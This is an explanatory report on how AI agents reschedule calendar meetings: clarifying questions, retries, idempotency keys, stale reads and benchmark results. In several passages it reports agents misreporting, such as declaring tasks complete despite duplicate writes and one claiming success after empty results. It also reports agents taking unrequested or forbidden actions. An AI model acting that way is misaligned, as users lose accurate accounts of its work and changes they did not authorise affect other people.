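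The code also needs checking, especially if the agent writes it during the task. In an example from *Agent-Editing World Model* (2026), an agent had to find a meeting time for Alice, Bob and Carol from three calendar files. Its first program found the events but couldn't extract their times, because the search pattern left out the letter "T" between the date and the hour. The corrected program found eight, six and six meetings in the three files. If the agent had treated the missing times as free time, it could have booked over any of these 20 meetings, even with a correct slot-finding program.

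### When to ask and when to assume

An agent can't resolve every doubt by looking things up. Dana's calendar can show a call next Tuesday, but not whether Dana remembered it. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts agents' responses to incomplete requests into three types. The agent asks a question, states an assumption and goes ahead, or shows no sign of having noticed that anything is missing. The benchmark tests research agents, and a user who sees a stated assumption can reject the answer. But if an agent changes a shared calendar before stating its assumption, it is too late to stop the notification to Sam.

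Models tend to ask too few clarifying questions. *AgentAbstain* (2026) reviews earlier tests in which agents invented missing arguments instead of asking for them, and in which ten models asked too rarely, especially later in conversations. Telling a model to ask doesn't reliably fix this. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that models prompted to ask either did so for every request or asked vague questions that didn't recover the missing information.

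Their alternative is to train the model with two rewards. One depends on whether the request was really ambiguous, which teaches the model when to ask. The other measures how useful the question was:

```
gain = log p(correct answer | conversation with the user's reply)
     − log p(correct answer | conversation without it)
```

A separate, fixed model supplies the probabilities. The idea resembles Toolformer's filter, with the user in place of the tool. "Could you tell me more?" would score low because the reply seldom makes the right action more predictable, whereas a specific question such as "Should I cancel tomorrow's call or move it to another day?" would score higher.

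Asking more questions doesn't always improve results. In tests on software tasks, *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that performance often levelled off or fell as agents asked more questions, partly because the extra answers added irrelevant material to the context. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) therefore has the agent ask only when it expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty about the goal and improve the tool call.

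On a calendar, the cost of a wrong guess matters as much as its probability. A simple rule is to ask when

```
chance that the assumption is wrong × cost of acting on it > cost of asking
```

Suppose the agent is 80% sure of its reading and that answering a question would take Dana half a minute. If the event is a private reminder that takes a minute to correct, the expected time lost by guessing is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 minutes, so the agent should act on its reading without asking. If a wrong move would waste 20 minutes of Dana and Sam's time in total, the expected loss is four minutes, and the agent should ask. These figures are illustrative. A model may estimate its own certainty poorly, so a developer might set the rule by type of action instead.

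If the agent does its lookups first, it needs to ask Dana only one question: "You already have a call with Sam next Tuesday at 9:00 your time, which is 13:00 in London that week. Should I cancel tomorrow's call and keep that one?"

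## Writing to the calendar: retries, stale reads and half-finished changes

Suppose Dana answers the agent's question with, "Keep next Tuesday's call, but do tomorrow's on Wednesday the 28th, 9:00 my time." The agent now has an exact time, 9:00 in New York and 13:00 in London on 28 October. It can change the date of tomorrow's occurrence, or create a new event for Wednesday and delete tomorrow's call. Either method can fail even when every value is right, because the request crosses a network and other people keep changing their calendars in the meantime.

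### What one write sets off

Saving an event usually triggers several other actions. According to Google's *Create events*, a new event appears on the main calendar of every attendee, and a setting called `sendUpdates` determines who also gets an email. In Outlook, according to Microsoft, an attendee receives the invitation as a message, and Outlook automatically creates an event for them. A meeting room is also an attendee, so inviting it can take the room away from another group. Each event can also have pop-up or email reminders.

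Google generates the video link separately, and the first response to a create request may list it as "pending". An agent that emails Sam straight away could send a message with no link in it.

Even an event without guests can affect other people. Google's "focus time" events reserve time for quiet work and have a setting that declines every conflicting invitation. If an agent blocks out Dana's Thursday morning with this setting on, that single write could decline three colleagues' meetings.

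A later write that reverses an earlier one as far as possible, known as a compensating action, can restore only some of these effects:

| Effect of the write | Can the agent restore the earlier state? |
|---|---|
| A new time, title or place | Yes, if the program saved the old values |
| A deleted event | Usually, for a while |
| A room given up | Only if nobody else has booked it |
| An email that Sam has read | No, a second email can only correct it |
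| Plans that Sam has changed | No, the agent can only ask Sam to change them back |

Google keeps the details of a deleted event on the organiser's calendar so the organiser can restore it, but warns developers that deleted events eventually disappear. Microsoft says that when an organiser cancels a meeting in Outlook, the event goes to the Deleted Items folder.

### A lost reply and a second invitation

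In the first fault, the agent's request succeeds but the reply never arrives. Here is how that might go on Monday morning, New York time, if the agent starts by creating the new event:

| Time | Calendar service | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | | Sends `create_event` for Wednesday |
| 10:00:01 | Stores event A and invites Sam | Waits |
| 10:00:02 | Sends a reply, which the network loses | Waits |
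| 10:00:30 | | Gets a timeout error |
| 10:00:35 | Stores event B and invites Sam again | Sends `create_event` again |
| 10:00:36 | Confirms event B | Tells Dana that the call is booked |

Sam now has two invitations to the same call. If Sam accepts one and declines the other as a duplicate, Dana may see the refusal and think Sam can't come. If 2% of 1,000 create requests lose their replies this way, an agent that always retries will create 20 duplicate meetings.

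The obvious precaution is to look at the calendar before trying again. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested how well agents do this. Nine recent models carried out office tasks, such as billing customers and announcing a software release, on six simulated services. The test system lost replies, delayed requests or delivered them twice, and a log of every completed action showed whether the agent had done anything more than once. These are the shares of runs with a duplicate:

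| Fault | Six strongest models | Two weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| The action succeeds but the reply is lost | 0.5% | 18% |
| The action succeeds but the service reports a server error | 8% | 47% |
| The action completes 90 seconds after the request | 56% | about 70% |
| The network delivers the request twice | 74% | 75% |

At these rates, 20 lost replies would lead to about 0.1 duplicates with a strong model and 3.6 with a weaker one. If the 20 requests were only delayed, a strong model would create about 11 duplicates. Li's services did not include a calendar, and the test system injected the faults, so the results don't show how often a real calendar service loses or delays a request.

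Strong models handle lost replies well because they usually search for the result before they retry. But when a request is delayed, the search finds nothing because the request hasn't arrived yet, so the agent sends another and both take effect.

Li proves that checking the calendar before retrying can't always prevent duplicates. Suppose a request times out, and it either failed completely or will take effect after a delay of δ. If it failed, an agent that always finishes the task must send it again within some time T. Let λ be the time a completed write takes to show up in a search. When δ is greater than T + λ, the agent sees the same thing in both cases until it retries. It therefore also retries when the original request is only delayed, and creates a duplicate.

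Waiting longer helps only if the delay has a known limit. When every delayed request took 90 seconds, a program that waited two minutes before checking reached 99% "exactly-once" success, meaning the agent finished the task without a duplicate. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, a program that waited an hour reached only 84%, and the average run took 50 minutes.

Checking can also give agents false confidence. The strong models duplicated a write in 13% of runs when they had no way to check whether it had gone through, compared with 28% to 31% when they could check. Without a check, they usually asked a human operator, who could see what had happened.

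Agents showed no sign of taking more care with actions they couldn't undo. After an unclear result, they repeated an email or comment without checking in 9.6% of runs and a reversible action in 6.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. They also seldom noticed their duplicates, and reported the task as complete in 90% of the runs that had one. Dana would probably learn about the second invitation from Sam rather than from the agent.

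Each of these tasks ended with an instruction to do everything exactly once, which a user like Dana would be unlikely to add. Without that instruction, duplicates rose from 4% to 7% for the strong models tested and from 29% to 51% for the weaker ones, counting only faults that a check could resolve.

### Identifiers that survive a retry

Repeating a request to create a meeting can add a second meeting. Developers can make the request idempotent, so that repeating it has no further effect, by attaching an idempotency key, an identifier that stays the same on every attempt. If the service has already processed a request with that key, it returns the original result without creating another meeting. This also works when the original request is delayed and arrives after the retry, because the service acts only on the first copy it receives.

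Both main calendar services support a version of this, under different names. In Google Calendar, a program can choose a new event's identifier. *Create events* recommends this to prevent duplicates when an operation fails after the event is stored. The identifier may contain only digits and the letters a to v, so a standard random identifier works once the program removes its hyphens. Google warns that its distributed system may not detect a duplicate identifier when an event is created, so a cautious program would read the calendar again after a retry.

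Microsoft Graph, the interface programs use to access Outlook calendars, has a `transactionId` field for new events. Microsoft says it helps avoid creating the same event twice when a program times out on a poor connection and retries. The program can't change the value after creating the event.

Li also tested what happened when every service accepted such keys. The models attached one in 98% of runs without being told to, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. For delayed requests, it fell from 61% to 9% across the four models in this comparison. None of the 432 retries of delayed requests that reused the original key produced a duplicate. Nearly all the remaining duplicates came from agents whose first attempt had no key. In two cases, the agent made up a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both retries produced duplicates.

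A model can defeat duplicate detection in this way because it writes each call afresh. These two requests describe the same meeting:

```
{"summary": "Call with Sam",   "start": "2026-10-28T09:00:00-04:00"}
{"summary": "Dana / Sam call", "start": "2026-10-28T13:00:00Z"}
```

A person would recognise them as the same call, but a program that compares the text would not. The method in Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, shows the problem. Their program checks whether an action has already succeeded before repeating it, and computes a key from four things:

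```
key = hash(agent, type of action, contents of the call, time period)
```

A hash function turns any text into a short code, and even a small change in the text gives a different code. If the model rewords the title or the retry falls in the next time period, the key changes and the service treats the retry as a new request. The tests showed substantially fewer duplicates at a similar success rate, but they covered only one small model and two tasks.

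*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) computes the key from selected fields only. A calendar tool could use the start time and guest list and ignore the title, if it first converted all times to one format. But by default, the tool returns its saved result for any repeated request within 24 hours. If Dana deleted the new call and asked for it again that afternoon, the tool could report success without creating anything.

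The safest place for the identifier is therefore the program that runs the model. It can generate a random identifier once for each intended meeting and save it with the request before the first attempt:

```
id = new random identifier
save id and the complete request, marked "outcome unknown"
send the request
if no reply arrives:
    send the saved request again with the same id
    look up the event by its id
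```

The model doesn't have to write anything again, so it can't reword the title or change the key. Saving the identifier outside the context also helps in long runs, when the program may drop older text to make room. A model that loses the record of its first attempt this way has no key to copy, and *Agent-First Tool API* lists such context truncation among the reasons that models repeat calls.

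Automatic retries by the software are safe only with such an identifier. In Li's tests, software that resent failed requests without one reduced exactly-once success from 72% to 50%, because it created duplicates before any error reached the model. Some developers prohibit these retries altogether. OpenWork Labs' *Edit or reschedule an Outlook calendar event*, the documentation for one agent tool, says never to repeat a change automatically after a timeout and to check the current state first. The tool's error response marks the outcome as "unknown" rather than the less accurate "failed".

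The wording of such safeguards matters too. One program in Li's study told the model that it would check before allowing a repeated write. GPT-6 Sol then asked the human operator for help in 3% of runs with a delayed request, down from 12%, and its duplicates rose from 50% to 71%. The model seems to have relied on a check that couldn't detect delayed requests.

### A slot that fills before the booking

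A stale read is information that was true when the agent fetched it but has since changed. It is harmless until the agent acts on it:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | The agent sees that Sam is free at 13:00 London time on 28 October |
| 10:01 | The agent asks Dana to approve the new time, but Dana is in a meeting |
| 10:20 | Sam accepts a client meeting at 13:00 on 28 October |
| 10:45 | Dana approves, and the agent creates the call |

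Suppose an agent finds a free slot in Sam's calendar, but someone else books it before the agent creates its event. The calendar service accepts the new event without an error, and Sam has two meetings at once. This can happen because a free/busy check only reads the calendars and does not reserve the slot. Calendar services also generally allow overlapping events because people often want them, for example when they plan to attend only half of a meeting.

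Checking again just before the write makes the problem much rarer. Suppose, for illustration, that bookings arrive independently and a free slot on Sam's calendar has a 10% chance of filling during an eight-hour working day. The chance that it fills in the 45 minutes between 10:00 and 10:45 is about 1%. If the agent checks again two seconds before it books, the chance falls below 0.001%. But several agents looking for a time in the same week may all choose the earliest common slot at almost the same moment, and then even a two-second gap can matter.

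A tentative event on Dana's calendar holds Dana's time but not Sam's. Sending Sam an invitation comes closest to reserving Sam's time, because it puts an event on Sam's calendar that other people's software can read, though Sam can still decline. For a meeting that would be hard to rearrange, the agent could send the invitation, check for overlaps afterwards and tell Dana about any it finds.

Security researchers call this kind of gap "time of check to time of use". Lilienthal and Hong (2025) were the first to study it in language model agents, in *Mind the Gap*. They focused mainly on attackers who change a file or web response after the agent has checked it, but Sam can cause the same problem by accident with an ordinary booking. Their benchmark has 66 tasks, and they tried three defences: rewriting the prompt, monitoring the checked data for changes, and combining the check and the action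 in one tool. Together, the three defences reduced the share of vulnerable trajectories from 12% to 8%.

For a calendar, the combined tool looks the most useful of the three. A `book_if_free` tool could check everyone's availability and then create the event, with no model step or approval in between. If anyone was busy, it would have to return "slot taken" so the model could look for another time.

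*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, found only two papers on this problem in agents, one of them *Mind the Gap*. The other showed that the problem was common in ten open-source browser agents, because a page can change between the agent's plan and its click. An agent that books meetings by clicking through a calendar's website would face the same risk.

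### Conditional updates

Dana might also change the event itself while the agent is working. Suppose the agent reads tomorrow's call, with Dana and Sam on the guest list, and prepares a new version with Wednesday's date. Meanwhile, Dana adds Priya from a phone. If the agent then sends the whole event back to the service, its old guest list replaces the new one, removing Priya.

A version tag prevents this. Google Calendar gives every event an `etag`, a short code that changes whenever the event changes. As Google's *Get specific versions of resources* explains, a program can return the tag with its update:

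```
PUT /calendars/primary/events/k3v9_20261020T130000Z
If-Match: (the etag from the earlier read)
```

The service makes the change only if the tag still matches. Otherwise it responds with error 412, "Precondition failed", and leaves the event unchanged. The program can then read the event again and decide what to do.

When an update fails because the event has changed, Google's sample code fetches the latest version, applies its new title and tries again, with a comment that real programs may need more complex logic. An agent that changed times in the same way would keep Priya on the guest list, but it would move the call back to Wednesday even if Dana had just moved it to Friday. The program should show the model what has changed, and ask Dana again if the change affects the time or the guests.

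The tag can change for reasons that don't matter to the program's edit. Sam's reply to the invitation is stored in the event, so the tag may change just because Sam clicked "yes". According to an answer to *outlooh webhook subscription send multiple trigger* on Microsoft Q&A, the mail server's internal updates can change an Outlook event's version several times after a single edit. A program can compare the fields it depends on, such as the start, end and guest list, and go ahead if they are the same.

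Microsoft's documentation is less clear about whether conditional updates are supported. Microsoft returns a tag with each new event and a `changeKey` that identifies the event's version. But its *Update event* page lists only an authorisation header and doesn't mention conditional updates. Microsoft says its command-line tool for deleting events does accept a tag. Before relying on conditional updates in Outlook, a developer should send one with an old tag to see whether the service rejects it.

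Version tags don't protect a free slot. The tag on Dana's event covers only that event, and Sam's client meeting is a separate event on another calendar. When Sam accepts the client meeting, Dana's event doesn't change, so the conditional update succeeds and the two meetings overlap.

### A move that stops halfway

An agent that moves a meeting by deleting it and creating another makes two writes, and it can stop after the first. This method may look careless, but Outlook gives agents a reason to use it. According to *Update event*, an occurrence of a series can't move to or past the day of the next occurrence. Tomorrow's call therefore can't move to Wednesday 28 October, because the series already has a call on the 27th. Outlook would also have rejected Dana's original request if the agent had taken it literally. The sequence might then be as follows:

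- 10:00, Monday. The agent tries to change the date of tomorrow's call, and Outlook returns an error.
- 10:01. The agent deletes tomorrow's call. Outlook sends Sam a cancellation, as Microsoft's *Delete event* says it does whenever an organiser deletes a meeting.
- 10:01. The agent reaches its step limit before it can create the new event.
- 9:00, Wednesday 28 October. Dana waits for Sam, who never received an invitation.

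When the calendar allows it, the agent should change the date of the existing event instead. A patch request, which sends only the fields to be changed, moves the call in one step. Google and Microsoft both keep the other fields as they were, except that Microsoft may recalculate some to fit the change. If the request fails, the call keeps its original date.

In Outlook, the text of an online meeting contains the details people need to join it. Microsoft warns that a program that replaces the text without preserving these details will disable the online meeting. An agent that patches the meeting this way to add an agenda could leave Sam unable to join.

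When the agent has to make two writes, it should create the new event before it deletes the old one. If it stops in between, Sam has the same call booked for both tomorrow and Wednesday, which is a nuisance, but either person on the call can ask about it. If the agent deletes first and then stops, neither calendar shows that a call is missing.

Controlling notifications can make the two writes look more like one move. Google's `sendUpdates` setting accepts "all", "externalOnly" (only guests who don't use Google Calendar) or "none", and Google's *Calendar API . events* shows that it applies to deletions as well as new events. An agent could make both changes with notifications off and then send Sam one message about the new time, though Google warns that some emails may still go out. Turning notifications off is also risky because, if the agent stops halfway, tomorrow's call could disappear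 from Sam's calendar without a cancellation email.

*Update event* describes no equivalent setting for Outlook. If an update changes only the guest list, Outlook usually notifies only the people it affects. Editing a series with several attendees may send more messages than the user expects, because Outlook sends one email for the series and another for every occurrence that someone has changed separately. If Dana had moved five of the weekly calls, one edit to the series would produce six emails.

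### Transactions and durable records

Databases prevent half-finished changes with transactions, which group several writes so that all of them take effect or none do. A calendar agent can't simply rely on a transaction, because the calendar and email services are separate systems and neither can undo a message that someone has read.

*Atomix* (2026) brings part of this idea to agents by separating when an agent acts from when its actions take effect. While the agent works, Atomix records what the agent reads and the effects its calls would have. It holds back effects where it can and releases them, including any that can't be reversed, when the whole task is ready. If the agent abandons the task, Atomix discards the held effects and uses compensating actions to reverse the others where possible.

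Staging is most useful when an agent explores several plans at once. Suppose it tries to arrange Dana's call for Wednesday and Thursday in parallel, then chooses Wednesday. Without staging, it may already have sent Sam an invitation as part of the Thursday plan. With a single plan, the agent can hold the email to Sam until both calendar changes have succeeded, so that it doesn't announce a move that didn't happen.

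On a calendar, though, releasing the effects still takes separate requests, and the program could crash between them. The program therefore needs a durable record, outside the model's context, of what it has done and what remains. Restoring the agent to an earlier point isn't enough. Li describes AgentRewind, a system that restores an agent's context and working files but treats calls to outside services as irreversible. When it runs the agent again, it takes the results of those calls from a log instead of repeating them.

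Agyemang and colleagues built such records for agents that write files. Their system writes the new version to a temporary file, checks it and then replaces the old file in a single step, so an interruption can't leave a half-written file. It can also reject a write if the file has changed since the agent read it, much as Google does with version tags. Each error includes a retry budget that shrinks with every identical attempt, and the tool blocks further attempts when the budget reaches zero. If the agent has to stop, it can save a handoff note with the task's status, the next steps and a hash of each finished file. The next agent compares the hashes with the current files and gets a warning if anything has changed.

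In a replay of the session in which an agent had resent the same rejected document five times, the new system needed two write attempts instead of six. The broader comparison with simpler methods is weaker evidence because some of its figures are estimates.

For Dana's call, the record could be short:

```
task:       move the 20 October call to 28 October, 9:00 New York
new event:  id 7f3c..., created and confirmed
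old event:  k3v9_20261020T130000Z, deletion sent, no reply yet
email:      not sent
```

After a crash, the program can see from this note that it must check the deletion before it writes to Sam. The check should cover everything Dana asked for. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues point out that finding a record doesn't prove it is complete, and their program allows three answers: the action succeeded, it didn't, or the result isn't clear yet. On Dana's calendar, success means the new event starts at 9:00 in New York on 28 October with the right Sam on the guest list, tomorrow's call is gone, and next Tuesday's is still there. If the result isn't clear, the program should wait and check again before telling Sam anything.

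## How often agents complete calendar and office tasks correctly

Checking Dana's calendar after the run shows whether one request succeeded. To estimate how often an agent succeeds, researchers use a benchmark, which is a set of tasks with a grading method. They give the agent hundreds of such requests, usually on copies of real services, and grade every run. Two grading methods can give very different results for the same runs.

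### Three ways of grading a run

One method compares the agent's tool calls with a list that the benchmark's developers wrote. If the list for Dana's request contains `search_events` followed by `update_event`, an agent that finds the meeting with `list_events` fails, even though it moves the right one.

Another method checks only the stored data after the agent stops. The checker might confirm that there is a call with Sam on 28 October at 9:00 New York time and that none remains on the 20th. Any sequence of tool calls that leads to this result passes. To catch unwanted changes as well, such as a deleted lunch with Priya, the checker can use a state diff, a list of every record that the agent added, changed or deleted during the run.

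In the last method, a second language model reads the record of the run and judges whether the agent succeeded. Companies often use such judges for deployed agents because a real customer's request comes without a correct answer to compare against. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, tested how far such a judge can replace a check of the stored data. In 2,160 simulated airline and shop conversations, the judge repeated its own verdict 98.2% of the time but agreed with the benchmark's check of the data only 56.2% of the time.

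The judge was especially poor at detecting writes that should not have happened. In 11 runs the agent made a forbidden change, and the judge passed 10 or 11 of them, depending on the information it received. A stronger judge passed six. A simple program caught all 11 by comparing whether a write happened with whether one should have. Eleven cases is a small sample, and the program would miss a meeting moved to the wrong day, because that task did call for a write. Still, a company that relies only on a judge could count harmful runs as successes.

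Judges do better when they have reference answers to compare against. In *MCP-Persona*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) divided each task into small checkpoints and gave the judge reference answers. The judge agreed with people on 91.5% of 970 checkpoints.

### Agent-Diff's calendar tasks

The most detailed calendar results come from Agent-Diff, the benchmark in which agents write code for copies of four office services. Of its 224 tasks, 60 use Google Calendar. Among these 60, 93% require the agent to update something, 78% to create something and 53% to delete something. In 50 of them, the agent has to look up an identifier that the request leaves out. The longest task needs at least 24 calls.

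Pysklo and colleagues grade each run with a state diff. For each task they wrote a list of assertions, each describing one expected change, such as "one event deleted, with this title". They also listed fields to ignore, such as the time of the last update. The program then calculates:

```
clean  = 1 if an assertion or an ignored field explains every change
         0 otherwise
points = clean × number of assertions satisfied
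score  = total points / total number of assertions
```

An agent that satisfies eight of ten assertions and also deletes an unrelated event gets no points for the task. Long tasks count for more because they have more assertions. If an agent completes a task with ten assertions and gets no points on another task with two, its score is 10/12, or 83%, but it has fully passed only one of the two tasks.

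These results are for prompts that contained the service's name and web address but no documentation. Box stores files, Linear tracks projects and Slack carries messages.

| Model | Calendar | Box | Linear | Slack | Overall score | Tasks fully passed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 87.5 | 76.6 | 94.8 | 86.1 | 88.1 | 76 |
| Devstral-2512 | 80.0 | 79.0 | 91.5 | 85.7 | 86.0 | 74 |
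| Qwen3-VL-235B | 71.0 | 68.4 | 82.0 | 75.8 | 79.2 | 65 |
| Kimi-K2-0905 | 72.3 | 66.5 | 88.2 | 82.2 | 75.4 | 64 |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 75.7 | 58.5 | 66.0 | 77.1 | 74.9 | 52 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 62.2 | 80.3 | 84.0 | 77.5 | 73.8 | 67 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 68.4 | 70.1 | 79.5 | 69.1 | 68.5 | 60 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 57.8 | 45.1 | 35.6 | 57.3 | 49.3 | 50 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 41.4 | 33.7 | 20.9 | 42.9 | 38.0 | 29 |

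The nine models averaged 68.5 on calendar tasks, between their averages for Box (64.2) and Linear (71.4). Some otherwise capable models had trouble with the calendar. Gemini-3-Flash, for example, scored about 15 to 22 points lower there than on the other services, which Pysklo and colleagues attribute to reasoning about time and availability. The best model failed to complete about a quarter of all tasks.

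The overall scores may be unreliable. Kimi-K2 beat Qwen3-VL on three services and trailed by 1.9 points on the fourth, yet its overall score is 3.8 points lower. No single set of task weights can produce both results, so the scores for each service and the pass rates are a safer guide. The list leaves out the largest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all nine models on it are now well behind the strongest ones.

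A language model classified the errors. It found wrong or invented arguments in 43% of runs, and skipped or unfinished parts of the task in 30%. In runs with unfinished parts, the agent almost never recovered. For most models, runs scored higher when the agent looked up the correct value after an error and lower when it repeated the same call. In one Box task, Claude Haiku 4.5 tried the wrong set of functions, got empty results and then reported success.

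Pysklo and colleagues also tested whether documentation helps agents. Putting the service's specification in the prompt raised the share of tasks that agents fully passed by 7.0 percentage points overall and 8.4 points on the calendar. Scores rose by only 2.4 points overall and 0.3 points on the calendar, apparently because documentation helped agents finish simple tasks more than long ones. The effect on calendar scores varied by model. Qwen3-VL's score rose by 12.3 points, while Claude Haiku 4.5's fell by 11.9. Adding the documentation of all four services at once lowered the average score on Linear by 4.0 points, perhaps because the irrelevant text distracted the agents.

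Much of what the agents knew came from training. Box released a new set of functions in July 2025, after most of the models' training data ended. Documentation raised scores by 19.0 points on tasks that used these functions, but by only 3.4 points on other Box tasks. Google's calendar interface is old and widely documented, so an agent that uses it well from memory may do much worse with a less familiar system, such as a hospital's own booking system.

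### Older benchmarks and their successors

WorkBench (2024), an early benchmark for office work, has 690 tasks and 26 tools and grades agents by the outcome. The first τ-bench, from the same year, added a conversation with a second language model, which plays a customer who wants, for example, to change a flight. The agent has to follow the company's written policy. According to *CAST* (2026), this benchmark had 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks, and about half of its tools could change data. Rebooking a flight is like rescheduling a meeting because the agent has to find the right record, check the rules and change only that record.

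Strong models now complete most tasks of this kind. In *J-tau*, a Japanese version with repaired tasks, Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026), in *J-tau*, report these success rates, in per cent:

| Model | Airline | Shop | Phone support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.7 | 84.5 | 99.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 89.3 | 81.6 | 98.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.7 | 83.0 | 90.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.0 | 78.9 | 79.5 |
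| Qwen3.5-9B | 49.3 | 35.7 | 50.0 |

GLM-5.2 may have had an advantage, because the same model played the customer and helped check that the tasks were solvable.

Scores fall again when agents have to find the rules themselves. Sierra, which maintains τ-bench, added a set of bank tasks called τ-Banking, where the policies are spread over 698 documents. Sierra's *τ-knowledge* reports that the best model completed 25.5% of the tasks at launch in March 2026, and that GPT-5.5 later reached 37.4%. Some agents did everything the customer wanted but also took an extra action, such as filing a fraud dispute when ordering a replacement card. A calendar agent would make the same kind of mistake if it moved Dana's call and then declined a conflicting meeting without being asked.

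*MCP-Persona* comes closer to a personal assistant's work. Its 173 tasks use copies of 12 personal services, including email, Slack and the office platform Lark, which has a calendar. In Wang and colleagues' main comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, passing 38.7% of the checkpoints. It passed more than 80% of a task's checkpoints in only about one task in ten. A newer model, Qwen3.5-Plus, reached 42.2% when it had only the tools from the services that each task needed.

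One task shows why these requests are hard. The agent had to schedule a review meeting hosted by a colleague named Zhao. The calendar tool accepted only Zhao's internal identifier, but the agent had only a phone number. Weaker models put the phone number in the identifier field or made up an identifier instead of using a lookup tool that would have supplied the right one.

The newest results cover a wider mix of everyday work. ShellBench, from the makers of the open-source agent OpenClaw, bases its tasks on patterns in real, anonymised conversations with AI (Koc, 2026: *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks*). Radar Digital's *ShellBench* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra ranked first among 12 models, but even the best agents failed nearly four tasks in ten. Of 53,100 runs, 15.7% involved a safety failure. Two calendar benchmarks, CalBench and CalConflictBench, focus on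 negotiation and preferences.

### Succeeding every time

The first τ-bench introduced pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds on the same task in all of k independent attempts, because an average success rate doesn't show whether an agent will succeed on the same task every time. An agent with a 90% chance of success on each attempt has a pass^8 of 0.9⁸, or about 43%. If it handled Dana's weekly call at that rate, it would have about a 57% chance of making at least one mistake in eight weeks.

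Researchers estimate pass^k by running each task n times and counting the successes, c:

```
pass^k for one task = (ways to choose k of the c successes)
                      / (ways to choose k of all n attempts)
```

For example, if an agent succeeds in four of five attempts at a task, six of the ten possible pairs of attempts contain two successes, so pass^2 for that task is 0.6. The benchmark's figure is the average over all tasks.

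An agent's pass^8 depends on how its failures are spread across tasks. Suppose two agents each succeed in 90% of attempts. The first has a 90% chance of success on every task, so its pass^8 is 43%. The second always completes nine out of ten tasks and always fails the other, so its pass^8 is 90%. The second agent would be easier to use, because its users could learn which requests to handle themselves.

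In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks in ThinkingBox, a simulated office. A run failed if it made wrong or extra changes or missed required ones. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of attempts. If every task had been equally hard, it would have succeeded in all 20 attempts on only about 0.03% of them, but it did so on 47.5%. Its failures were therefore concentrated in some of the tasks. Kimi-K3 succeeded nearly as often, in 57.4% of attempts, but succeeded all 20 times on only 17.6% of tasks.

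Another common figure, pass@k, counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. By that measure, Qwen3.8-27B solved 89.4% of the ThinkingBox tasks in 20 attempts, though it succeeded all 20 times on 10.9%. The measure makes sense for programming, where someone can generate 20 versions of a program, test them and keep one that works. On a live calendar, changes from the failed attempts would remain. Li and colleagues also found that many failed runs ended normally after valid write calls, so neither an error message nor the agent's final reply would have revealed the failure.

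τ-Banking shows a similar drop over fewer attempts. Sierra reports that GPT-5.5's rate fell from 37.4% for one attempt to 20.6% for four in a row. That is more than double the best figure at launch (9.3%), so consistency on these tasks has improved along with accuracy.

#### What changes between runs

To examine the steps behind such differences, Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times on each of 19 tasks, four of them about scheduling. The tools were simulated and always gave the same answer to the same call, so any variation came from the model. Consistency across runs, where 1 means identical, was 0.87 for the order of the tools and 0.69 for their arguments. Scheduling tasks were more consistent, at 0.91 and 0.77, while deliberately vague requests, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", scored 0.79 and 0.52.

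Agents completed 77.1% of the runs correctly. The rate was 90.2% where the order of tools was consistent and 61.2% elsewhere. Variation in the arguments had no clear link with success, and Yagubyan concludes that it is mostly harmless. That is plausible for search terms or the wording of an email, but start times and guest lists can vary much less without causing errors, and the grading checked only key arguments. An agent that always calls `search_events` and then `update_event` can still move the same call to a different day each time.

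Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured consistency for 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each task five times and calculated, from the share of successes p:

```
outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²
```

A task's consistency score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0.36 if it succeeds in four of five attempts. Consistency is therefore separate from accuracy, and an agent that reliably fails can still score high. On Princeton University's results page *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, the most accurate agent has an accuracy of 83.1% and a consistency of 0.77, while another has an accuracy of only 32.1% and a consistency of 0.69.

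Rabanser and colleagues found that consistency remained modest even in recent models, and that small models often matched or beat large ones. Their overall reliability score, which also covers robustness and the accuracy of an agent's stated confidence, rose only a little over two years, much less than accuracy did. Most agents coped well with faulty tools, but many did worse when the same request was reworded. For Dana, "move my call" and "push my call back" might give different results. The reliability score depends on how Rabanser and colleagues chose and weighted their measures. They also corrected an earlier preprint's calculation of consistency, so older quotations of those figures may be wrong.

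### Faults in the benchmarks

Errors in the benchmark caused some of the failures in these scores. Princeton's page *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists 24 of the 50 airline tasks as faulty, a problem the 2025 SABER study identified. Some answer keys contained wrong passenger details or required a cancellation that the airline's policy prohibited. Other tasks were ambiguous or asked for changes to flights on past dates. The highest accuracy on Princeton's pages is 58.8% for all 50 tasks and 83.1% for the 26 without faults, so older scores understate what some models could do.

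Maintainers have since repaired many tasks. Sierra's *τ³-Bench* credits outside audits, including one by Amazon, with many of the corrections to the airline, shop and phone tasks. But Yano and colleagues still found faults in about 10% of the airline and shop tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 27.8% of attempts on six faulty airline tasks in English, compared with 95.1% on 41 other airline tasks. A model with these results has little room to improve on the airline tasks until someone repairs the remaining faulty ones.

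The simulated customer can also cause failures. In the Japanese shop tasks, GLM-5.2 failed 63 of 342 attempts. A judge model attributed 36 of those failures to the customer and 23 to the agent.

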